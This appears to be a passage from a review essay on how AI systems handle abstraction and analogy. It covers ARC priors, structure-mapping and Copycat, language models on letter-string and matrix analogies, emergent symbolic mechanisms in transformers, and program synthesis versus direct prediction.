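With ARC, researchers can measure what a prior is worth by adding it to a solver and seeing how the score changes. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, did this with a small image-processing network that handles no text. It learns from the 400 public training puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each, and then uses test-time training on each new puzzle. The table gives the scores that Hu and colleagues report on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as they added one assumption after another:

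| What the network has | Score |
|---|---|
| A grid treated as one long row of cells | 26.8% |
| + a row and a column for each cell | 32.8% |
| + relative positions in both directions | 43.0% |
| + a larger canvas, read in patches of 2×2 | 45.4% |
| + grids placed at random spots on the canvas | 48.3% |
| + grids enlarged by random amounts | 54.5% |

The additions doubled the score, although none contains a rule for any puzzle. They encode that a grid has two dimensions, that neighbouring cells belong together, and that a pattern is still the same pattern when it is moved or enlarged. By combining several networks, Hu and colleagues reached 60.4 percent, about the same as the human average of 60.2 percent they cite for these puzzles.

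The value of a prior depends on what else the network has. Adding two-dimensional positions early raised the score by about 16 points. Replacing them with one-dimensional positions in the finished network lowered it by only 3.5 points, perhaps because the other additions had given the network some of the same knowledge.

These priors are about space. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested priors about objects in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*. They trained a separate network for each of 400 puzzles on a million examples of that puzzle, so none of the networks had to infer a rule from a handful of cases. A standard vision network still got only 18 percent of new examples right, often because it got the size of the output grid wrong. Marking the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and giving each cell two-dimensional coordinates, raised this to 66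 percent. Also giving the network the position of each object, which a program identified automatically, raised it to 75 percent. That step changed other information about position too, so object positions may account for only part of the nine-point gain.

For these networks, at least, information about the layout of the page helped much more than information about the objects. Perhaps the networks could identify the objects without help once they had information about which cells were next to each other.

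### Priors in the architecture and the data

Believers in innate knowledge can reply that none of these networks started from nothing, because their designers put priors into the architecture and the training data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in answer to Sutton, noting that image-recognition networks had become a showpiece for learning even though engineers had designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern networks contain some such assumptions.

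Hu and colleagues' table supports this reply as far as architecture is concerned, but their training data also contains assumptions. During test-time training, they give the network copies of each puzzle with the colours swapped, which teaches it something people take for granted, that colours have no order.

The choice of videos similarly affected V-JEPA. When Garrido and colleagues trained it only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, it scored close to chance on IntPhys. It did well when trained on instructional videos, even when they used only 128 hours of them, shown repeatedly. Choosing the right videos gives the network some help, just as writing a rule about objects would.

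Still, the reply does not show that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects. An untrained V-JEPA with the same architecture scored 51 percent on hidden objects, so the trained model learned from videos to expect that hidden objects still exist. Everyone in this dispute accepts that a learner needs some priors. Core knowledge theory claims more specifically that people's priors are about objects, numbers, places and agents, but the priors that helped in these experiments were mostly more general.

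Built-in priors can also substitute for training on other puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, compared Hu and colleagues' network with TRM, a small network without the same visual design, giving both the same amounts of training. When each was trained only on the puzzle it was being tested on, the visual network solved up to 35.5 percent of puzzles and TRM up to 19.6 percent. Earlier training on other ARC puzzles nearly closed the gap, raising the best scores to 40.0 and 37.5 percent. The visual network is more than twice as large, and each score comes from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But TRM gained about four times as many points from the earlier training, as one would expect if it had to learn some of what was built into the visual network.

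The best large language models solve nearly every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle when given the grids as lines of digits. They must have learned in training how a grid is laid out, along with whatever they know about objects and containers. So a system can solve these puzzles without built-in core knowledge if it first gets a great deal of training.

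## Is flexible analogy an ability that models lack?

Knowledge of objects and space helps with an unfamiliar problem only if the solver sees how it applies. People often see this by analogy. For example, someone who first hears of a bridge loan can understand it by thinking of a bridge across a river. Some researchers therefore think that a machine needs a mechanism for making analogies, and two groups have specified one precisely enough to run as a program.

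### Lining up relations

Gentner (1983) argues in *Structure-Mapping* that an analogy carries over the relations between things more than their properties. Rutherford's atom can be compared to the solar system because electrons circle the nucleus much as planets circle the sun, even though the nucleus isn't yellow like the sun.

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on this theory, needs both situations as logical statements. A simplified version of the example might look like this:

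```
Solar system                        Atom
attracts(sun, planet)               attracts(nucleus, electron)
                                    attracts(electron, nucleus)
heavier(sun, planet)                heavier(nucleus, electron)
revolves-around(planet, sun)        revolves-around(electron, nucleus)
yellow(sun)
cause(attracts(sun, planet),
      revolves-around(planet, sun))
```

As Mitchell explains, SME first pairs relations that have the same name, then the objects that play the same part in them. "Revolves-around" pairs the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. "Attracts" could pair the sun with either one, because the nucleus and the electron attract each other.

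SME then combines the pairings into the largest consistent sets it can find. In a consistent set, each thing has only one partner, and two statements match only if everything inside them matches too. This example has two such sets. One pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, which keeps three relations, while the other swaps the partners and keeps only one.

Finally, SME scores the sets, favouring relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. In the solar system, the statement about causes connects the attraction to the orbit. The atom's description has no such statement, but it has counterparts for the attraction and the orbit, so SME can infer that the nucleus's attraction makes the electron revolve. SME leaves out the sun's colour because it is not connected to anything else.

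Lovett and colleagues used SME to solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. A typical problem is a 3×3 grid of figures with the last one missing. The solver works out how the figures change along the rows and columns, then picks the missing one from a set of answers. A second program described the figures, SME compared the descriptions, and the combined system solved 56 of 60 problems. But people had already divided the drawings into objects for it.

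### Building the description while mapping

Hofstadter objects that whoever supplies SME's descriptions has already worked out much of the analogy. Mitchell illustrates this with Joe Biden's remark that he is a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. A programmer might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two (Biden and the next generation). SME could not match these descriptions, though a person would adjust one to fit the other without noticing.

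In the 1980s Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat, a program that describes two situations and maps one onto the other at the same time. It works on letter-string puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?"

The program has four parts. A network of concepts, such as "successor" and "opposite", holds its knowledge of letters. A workspace holds its current description of the strings. Many small agents build and tear down parts of that description, partly at random. The fourth part is a number called the temperature, which falls as the description becomes more coherent. As the temperature falls, the agents act less randomly.

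In the example, the agents may first find that both strings are runs of successive letters and that c has become d. This suggests the rule "replace the last letter with its successor". But Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again after z, so z has no successor. The temperature goes up and the agents try other descriptions.

One of them may now find that abc begins at the start of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end. This activates the concept "opposite", so the program matches a with z and c with x. Other concepts then change too, which Hofstadter calls conceptual slippage. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

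Other answers are defensible, such as xyd, which replaces the last letter with d. But wyz is attractive because a single change of viewpoint accounts for every part of it. It also shows why Hofstadter and Mitchell wanted to keep description and mapping together. If a program described xyz before mapping it, nothing in particular would lead it to record that z is the last letter of the alphabet.

Gentner and the other developers of SME replied that a separate mapping step doesn't require fixed descriptions, because the mapper can send descriptions back for revision when they match poorly. Some versions of SME do this to a limited extent. They also thought the claim that analogy is a kind of perception was too vague to be a technical proposal, and that a program tailored to a tiny world of letters was poor evidence about analogy in general.

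The reply shows that SME's design could be flexible, but in published examples another program or a person supplied nearly all of the description. Copycat depended on people too, since its makers wrote its network of concepts by hand. A language model can now do some of this work. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) describes a descendant of SME called FAME, in which a language model extracts the relations from a text and a search program maps them. A language model may also be able to make analogies without SME or Copycat.

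### GPT-3 against university students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 could draw flexible analogies. They gave it four kinds of analogy problem without any practice and compared its performance with that of students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

GPT-3 was tested on a new version of Raven's matrices made of digits. In an easy example, the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, so the answer is 5. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of digit matrix, though the best student solved them all. The result was striking because earlier neural networks had needed enormous amounts of training on such puzzles. One design reached 63 percent after training on more than a million matrix problems, but it scored only 15 percent on RAVEN, a more varied set where guessing would give 12.5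 percent.

The letter-string problems used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. Harder versions added a step, such as taking a change shown with letters and applying it to numbers or to a string in reverse order. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times those of the 57 students. The types of problem on which GPT-3 was less accurate tended to be those on which the students were less accurate (correlation 0.7).

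GPT-3 did worse than the students at reading a story and choosing which of two others had the same pattern of cause and effect. Of the 54 students, 15 chose correctly every time.

Webb and colleagues had invented the digit matrices, so GPT-3 could not have seen them before. It may have seen letter-string problems, since several websites discussed them.

### Scrambled alphabets

If GPT-3 had an abstract idea of "the next letter", it should have been able to apply it to an alphabet in a new order. Hodel and West (2023) tested this in *Response* with an alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, which they included in every problem. Some problems also used steps of two letters, so that if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a.

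With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in four of the six categories. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which didn't require finding a letter missing from the string. The accuracy of 121 students stayed about as high as on the original problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger set of tests on several hundred people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also varied the digit matrices and the stories:

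| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest type, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings with three further steps of abstraction | 26% | 20% |
| Digit matrices, last cell blank | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, a random cell blank | 77% | 48% |
| Stories, correct one listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct one listed second | 78% | 72% |

The digit matrix results are the most revealing. Moving the blank leaves the rule unchanged, and GPT-4 always identified the blank cell in a separate check. When the blank comes last, filling it in also continues the text, which is what a language model is trained to do. GPT-4's apparent skill may have depended partly on this. The story results are less certain because there were only 18 stories.

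### Was the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that scrambled alphabets test something besides analogy. They argued that a solver must work out k's position in the list to find the letter two places after it in an unfamiliar order, and that language models were bad at counting. So they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code. It usually converted the letters to numbers, and it then did about as well as people given the same kinds of problem.

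Matching people did not require a very high score. The reply's list of errors implies that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems: 40 of the 60 with one-letter steps and 30 of the 60 with two-letter steps. People solved 51.5 percent of the problems with two-letter steps. GPT-4 did equally well with a freshly scrambled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

GPT-4's results on the ten problems that involved extending a sequence by a step of two support the counting explanation. It used code to measure the step in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

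Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A person can find the next letter by looking along the list, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed able to do this too. Asked directly, it named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97 percent of the time when the letters involved had moved.

The versions of GPT-4 with and without code also differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, but let the version with code explain its reasoning at length, which may account for some of the improvement.

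The reply shows that a system built on GPT-4 could work out and explain rules in an alphabet it had never seen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only repeated familiar sequences. The reply leaves open how much of the original failure was due to trouble with counting, and that trouble cannot explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank in a matrix moved or when the correct story came second.

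As on ConceptARC, an answer scored as wrong can reflect a preference for another rule. GPT-4 with code got all 20 "fix the sequence" problems wrong, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that fitted the example. For instance, if b f g h i becomes e f g h i, the solver has to change h i r k l in the same way. The intended answer is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence, but "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example. Across all problem types, 46 percent of GPT-4's errors followed such a rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in an earlier study.

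### Children and unfamiliar symbols

Adults have had decades of practice with codes and puzzles, so comparing models with children is fairer in some ways. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. All of them got the same five problems in the ordinary alphabet, in Greek letters and in a made-up list of symbols.

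| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no worse with unfamiliar symbols than with letters, but every model did worse with the symbols. Some models may have done worse because they couldn't follow the order of the new list. That doesn't seem to be true of Claude 3.5, which could name neighbouring symbols about as well as neighbouring letters.

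The models also made different errors from people. If ab becomes acc, then gh should become gii, but models sometimes copied the cc and answered gcc. GPT-4o made this kind of error in 13 percent of its answers and Gemma in 21 percent, while the children and adults never did.

However, the test limited the models' answers to at most ten tokens, which gave them little chance to work through the problem. Children could look over the row of symbols for as long as they needed. The study therefore shows that these models lacked a child's flexibility when answering at once, but it leaves open whether they would have lacked it if they could have reasoned first.

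### Reasoning models on the same test

The leading models of 2026 work through problems before answering. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these models 1,200 problems each from the scrambled-alphabet test that Webb and colleagues used, apparently without giving them tools for running code.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
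|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 at low effort still solved 89 percent of the one-step problems. The failure that Hodel and West found in GPT-3 has almost disappeared in the best of these models. A language model trained to reason can apply "the next letter" to an unfamiliar alphabet without SME or Copycat attached. It might still line up relations internally, perhaps with circuits that behave like abstract symbols, but nobody had to program it to do so.

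Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and the problems had been public for at least two years, so they could have been in a model's training data. That can't fully explain the high scores, because GLM-5.3 could also have been trained on the problems and did badly. But Long and colleagues could easily have checked by using a new alphabet, as Webb and colleagues had already done.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. On "fix the sequence" with steps of two, Qwen solved 3 percent of the problems, GLM 7 percent and Kimi 48 percent. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not analyse the errors. If these models made errors like GPT-4's, many of their wrong answers followed another valid rule.

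GPT-5.4's lead over people is also probably smaller than it looks. The human score of 51.5 percent on two-step problems comes from 97 online participants who had no practice with scrambled alphabets and were paid $3 for at most ten minutes. Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved 75 percent of the simplest problems in their study, and the students in Hodel and West's study did well even with steps of two.

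### Analogies between distant things

Letter strings are very similar to each other. *ARCANA* tests analogies between less similar things, from real objects and events to coloured grids. In one of its 200 puzzles, ice melts when it touches hot water, and both become cold water. On the grid, teal and red cells turn blue, and their total number stays the same.

Eighty undergraduates got 58 percent of their answers exactly right with one attempt per puzzle, and 94 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. GPT-5.2 solved 48 percent with twelve attempts, Gemini 3 Pro 29 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7 percent. These models date from late 2025 and had to write out the grids directly instead of writing programs to produce them.

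Finding the analogy seemed to help, as people who could say what a puzzle represented were more likely to solve it. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini always recognised the pulley and solved 67 percent, while GPT-5.2 never recognised it and solved none. But puzzles can sometimes be solved without the analogy. One represents Kepler's second law, according to which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Someone who has never heard of Kepler could solve it by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same. So a score on *ARCANA* reflects skill with grids and general knowledge as well as analogy.

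The same researchers built ConceptSIR, a system that imitates Copycat's slippage. It prompts a language model to suggest what a puzzle might represent, moves from these ideas to related ones, and turns each into a program to test on the examples. ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 puzzles that were chosen mainly because they were hard for models. Perhaps the models had learned the relevant concepts but didn't produce them without this prompting. However, ConceptSIR also checks its programs and revises them over several rounds, which may have helped as much as the slippage.

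The evidence on stories is older. Lewis and Mitchell cite a set of more than 1,000 story problems on which people beat every model tested, by the widest margin when the stories were about very different things. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that larger models did better on another story test, but that the benefit of size shrank as the stories got longer. Reasoning models may well have closed some of this gap, as they did with letter strings, but that needs testing.

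### Noticing an analogy nobody asked for

Almost all of these tests present two situations and tell the solver to compare them. In ordinary life, people have to think of the useful comparison themselves. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) calls this step retrieval and lists it with mapping as one of the processes of analogical reasoning. SME and Copycat don't include retrieval, since both are given the two situations.

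People are not very good at retrieving relevant analogies either. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reports that in one version of the experiment, between 35 and 43 percent of participants solved the problem without a hint that the story was relevant. In another version, everyone who got the hint solved it.

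Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same problem. Without the story, it proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. With the story about the general, it produced the solution with several rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the useful one, it proposed the injection again, but it corrected its answer when prompted to consider the earlier stories. This looks very much like what people do, though it comes from only a few trials with one model.

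Noticing an analogy is useful only if the analogy is good. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, illustrate this with a company that wants to rent out drones by the flight hour instead of selling them. A manager might think of razors and blades, because both businesses combine a durable product with regular payments. But razor companies make their money on the blades, whereas maintenance and parts would be a cost to the drone company. Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour of engine use, is a much better match.

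Puranam and colleagues gave 199 business students and GPT-4 two stories and two problems, where each story fitted one of the problems. GPT-4 solved more of the problems than the students. It almost never overlooked a relevant story, but it often used the wrong one, usually because the story superficially resembled the problem. The students used the wrong story less often but missed more of the relevant ones.

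Even here, the solver was shown the stories. A harder test would give a model a long series of real tasks. Early on, it might work out a timetable for ships in a harbour, and much later face a hospital problem with the same underlying structure, with no hint that the two are connected. Other copies of the model would get the hospital problem after unrelated tasks. If the copies that had done the harbour task did better, they had probably recognised the analogy. Researchers could add tasks that resemble the hospital problem only on the surface, to see whether the model mistakes them for analogies.

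### Choosing how to describe the problem

Copycat's answer wyz depends on treating z as the end of the alphabet and not just as the letter after y. The problems Long and colleagues used never require such a change in description, because the second string differs from the first only in its letters. GPT-5.4's score of 99 percent is therefore good evidence that it can apply a rule to new material, but little evidence of whether it can find a new description when the first one fails.

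Some of Lewis and Mitchell's harder problems do require flexible analogy. The solver might have to treat pairs of letters as single units, or see that a string runs backwards. On problems with one such step, people gave the expected answer 36 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 27 percent of the time. With three steps, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on these problems than on those that demand less flexibility. Running them again with a current reasoning model would be more informative than testing it on another scrambled alphabet.

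A good test would also need a better way to mark answers. The xyz problem has no single correct answer, and wyz has been in print for decades, so it could be in a model's training data. Researchers could instead write new problems of this type, collect answers from people and models, and have other people rate the answers without knowing their source. They could also examine a model's reasoning to see what it does when its first rule fails, as "take the next letter" does at z. Copycat searches for another way to describe the strings, while a less flexible solver might restart the alphabet at a and answer xya.

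## Does abstraction need explicit symbols and programs?

SME and Copycat use explicit symbols, such as "revolves-around" and "successor", that a programmer wrote and anyone can read. GPT-5.4 has no such symbols built in, yet it applied "the next letter" to a scrambled alphabet almost without error. Many cognitive scientists had argued that a neural network could not do this reliably unless it contained symbols in some form.

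### John loves Mary

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known version of the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". By contrast, a tourist who has memorized whole sentences from a phrase book may be able to ask where the station is but not where the hospital is.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and explained it by structure. On their account, a thought has parts that keep their meaning when rearranged, and the mind combines these parts by rules that apply whatever the parts are. This would explain why someone who can think one of the two thoughts about John and Mary can also think the other, since both use the same parts and the same rule.

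A neural network of the 1980s offered no such guarantee, since researchers could train it to represent only one of the two sentences as easily as both. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be systematic because it implements a symbol system, as the transistors in a computer do. But they argued that the symbols would then still explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.

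### Variable binding

In "x loves y", x and y are variables, slots that any suitable item can fill. Variable binding means temporarily assigning a particular item to each slot. Applying an ARC rule also requires binding. For "colour the largest shape red", the solver has to bind "the largest shape" to a different shape in each grid.

Binding is awkward for neural networks because they store everything as lists of numbers. Suppose the list for John is (1, 2) and the list for Mary is (3, 1). If a network added the lists for the words in a sentence, John and Mary would contribute (4, 3) to both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The two sentences would have the same sum, which would not show who loves whom.

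The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. Each role gets a list of numbers as well, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. The network multiplies every number in an item's list by every number in the list for its role, which gives a small table, and then adds the tables together:

Σ f_i ⊗ r_i,

where f_i is an item, r_i is its role and ⊗ is this multiplication. For the two sentences, the result is:

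```
John loves Mary          Mary loves John
lover   loved            lover   loved
  1       3                3       1
  2       1                1       2
```

The sentences now differ, and the network can find the lover by reading the left-hand column. When the lists for the roles are less tidy, this takes a simple calculation. John is (1, 2) in both sentences and only changes columns, so whatever the network can do with John as the lover, it can also do with John as the loved. A network can therefore be systematic in principle, but Smolensky's solution doesn't show that a network will learn to work this way if nobody designs it to.

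### A network that practises combining words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether an ordinary transformer could learn to be systematic. They showed 25 people a few made-up words and the rows of coloured circles they stood for. "Dax" meant a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax fep" three red circles. People then had to work out new combinations such as "zup fep", which should be three yellow circles. Other words put one colour on both sides of another or swapped the order of two phrases. People got the row exactly right about 81 percent of the time.

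Lake and Baroni trained the network on many small invented languages, an approach they call meta-learning for compositionality. The words meant something different in each language, so the network could succeed only by working out their meanings from a few examples and then combining them. On the test that people had taken, it was right about 82 percent of the time. It also made mistakes similar to people's, such as giving one circle for each word, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training.

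The experiment refutes the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to combine new words systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a design that makes systematicity inevitable, and the experiment doesn't quite meet that demand, because different training would have produced an unsystematic network. But it isn't obvious that people meet it either, since every adult in the experiment had been combining words for decades and may have learned to be systematic too. A bigger weakness is that the network failed on benchmark tests with longer or more complex structures than it had practised on. Someone who knew the rule for "fep" would have no trouble applying it in a longer sentence.

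### Passing on only relations

Another approach changes the network's design without building in any symbols. With a relational bottleneck, the later parts of a network receive information about how its inputs relate to each other but not about what the inputs are. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, the abstractor, which alters a transformer's attention step.

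In ordinary attention, position i compares itself with every position j, which gives a weight w_ij, and then collects

Σ_j w_ij v(x_j),

where v(x_j) carries information about the content of position j. The abstractor computes the weights in the same way but collects

Σ_j w_ij s_j,

where s_j is a learned list of numbers that does not depend on the content at all.

In the sequence "lamp river lamp", the third word matches the first, so the third position gives most of its weight to s_1. The same happens in "fork cloud fork", and the output is practically identical even though the two sequences share no words. A network that has learned to handle one sequence can therefore already handle the other, and several studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that such networks learn abstract tasks from relatively little data.

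The drawback of the bottleneck is that some rules depend on content. For example, "remove the red shape" needs the colour itself, so a practical system would have to send that information by another route. The bottleneck is also not needed to solve problems, since the leading language models use ordinary attention.

### Symbols that nobody put in

Yang and colleagues looked for something like an abstractor inside Llama3-70B, an ordinary open-weight language model. They gave it sequences of random words in the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, the correct continuation of "lamp river lamp, cup fox cup, tree song" is "tree". Llama got 95 percent of these right after two examples. Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to show that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules, and that finding became a standard argument for symbols in the human mind.

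The team proposed that the model solves the task in three steps. Each step relies on a different group of attention heads, the small units that carry out the attention operation in each layer:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, notice that the third word of an example repeats the first and mark it as an "A", whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the marks in the earlier examples and predict that an "A" comes next.
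- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up which word is the "A" in the current example and produce "tree".

To test this, they ran the model on a second prompt, "river lamp lamp, fox cup cup, song tree". The right continuation is again "tree", but this time because the pattern is ABB. They then copied the output of the proposed symbol heads from the second run into the first. If those heads carried the word itself, nothing should change, because the words at the copied positions were the same in both runs. If they carried the mark "B", the model should continue the first prompt with its second word, "song". The copied outputs pushed the model towards "song".

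Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that mattered most in the copying test. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause the same drop. This is much stronger evidence than the similar internal states that Mondorf and colleagues found for ARC-style puzzles, because here intervening in the model changed its answers.

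However, the marks were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. People's reasoning varies in the same way, so human symbols may be equally approximate.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also develop symbol abstraction heads. Llama could have picked up its symbols from text written by symbol-using people, but such text isn't necessary, at least when the task itself rewards abstraction. The transformer's design may help, since attention compares inputs with each other and keeps that comparison separate from the content it passes on.

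ABA patterns involve only sameness and position. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied richer material, including arithmetic, logic, computer code and English sentences. They asked whether networks come to use Smolensky's tensor products without being designed to.

Their method builds a deliberately symbolic imitation of part of a network. One of their networks, for example, reads a list of letters such as Q M Z, turns it into a single list of numbers, and writes the letters out in reverse. The researchers trained a second model to produce the same numbers using only the formula

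W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where the items are the letters, the roles are their positions, and W and b stretch and shift the result. They then fed the formula's numbers into the original network in place of its own. If the network still reversed the list, the formula had captured what it needed. Across several types of small network and seven language models, behaviour changed little or not at all.

Any network that reverses lists must record the order somehow, but the network does so with reusable parts, rather than a separate code for every combination, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". To rule out separate codes, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. They also moved "clever" from the subject to the object in a model's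 representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the inputs are short and orderly. Still, this symbolic structure is almost exactly what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a systematic mind would need. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the structure to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but forms a picture from further away.

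### The shortest explanation

Other researchers want the symbols out in the open, as a program. In program synthesis, a solver looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output and then runs it on the test input. Many programs may fit, so the solver needs a way to choose. A common principle is to minimise

L(p) + L(D | p),

where L(p) is the length of program p in bits and L(D | p) is the number of bits needed to describe whatever the program leaves unexplained in the data D. Researchers call this the minimum description length. ARC Prize lists CompressARC as based on the same principle, though it compresses each puzzle with a small neural network.

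Here is an invented puzzle with six cells in each row:

```
Example 1    2 0 0 0 0 0  →  2 2 2 2 2 2
Example 2    0 0 7 0 0 0  →  0 0 7 7 7 7
```

Suppose a programming language has 16 words, so each word takes 4 bits. The program "fill row" takes 8 bits and spreads the colour over the whole row. It gets the first example right but paints two cells too many in the second. Correcting each cell takes 6.9 bits: 3.6 to specify which of the 12 output cells is wrong and 3.3 to specify which of ten colours it should have. The program "fill row rightwards" takes 12 bits and gets everything right.

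| Explanation | Program | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill row | 8 bits | 13.8 bits | 21.8 bits |
| Fill row rightwards | 12 bits | 0 | 12 bits |
| No rule, list every output cell | 0 | 39.9 bits | 39.9 bits |

The longer program is the better explanation because its total description is shorter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the longer program is about 900 times as probable as its rival. With only the first example, "fill row" would have been the better explanation, at 8 bits against 12. A more complicated rule becomes the better choice only when it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the program.

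The result depends heavily on the language the programs are written in. In the puzzle with the frame and the dots, "the dot inside the frame" and "the dot with the lower number" both fit the examples perfectly, so the choice between them depends on which has the shorter program. Python has a built-in function for finding the lowest number, but "inside" would take several lines to define. A solver that looks for the shortest Python program would therefore tend to prefer the lower-number rule, which no person would think of. Program length is a good measure of simplicity only if the language already has the right concepts, so program synthesis still leaves open where those concepts come from.

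The other difficulty is searching for the right program. With 16 words, there are 4,096 possible programs of three words and about a trillion of ten. Most current ARC solvers therefore use a neural network to generate programs that are likely to work, instead of trying every combination.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

A solver can also skip the program and predict the output grid directly. ARC researchers call this transduction, and they call writing a program first induction. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to write output grids. To make the puzzles, the team wrote 100 programs by hand, each of which solved one ARC puzzle and could generate new inputs for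 it. A larger language model then varied and recombined these programs to produce 100,000 puzzles.

Each copy failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Each method kept solving much the same puzzles when training was repeated from different random starting points, so the difference wasn't luck. On ConceptARC, the programs did better on counting, while direct prediction did better on perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. That seems natural, since it is easy to write a loop that counts to seven but hard to specify what makes an irregular shape look "tall". Programs also did better when a puzzle combined several concepts.

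Another advantage of programs is that the solver can check them against the examples. Li and colleagues therefore used a program if they found one that fitted the examples, and direct prediction otherwise. A larger version of the system, trained on up to 400,000 puzzles, solved 38 percent of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with programs, 43 percent with direct prediction and 56.75 percent with both, which is close to the human average. But about 9 percent of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid, because they followed a different rule from the intended one.

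Using programs also took a lot of compute, since the full system wrote 20,000 of them per puzzle. The contest's limits forced the team to cut that to a few hundred, and programs then solved only 4 percent of the private puzzles, compared with 18 percent for direct prediction.

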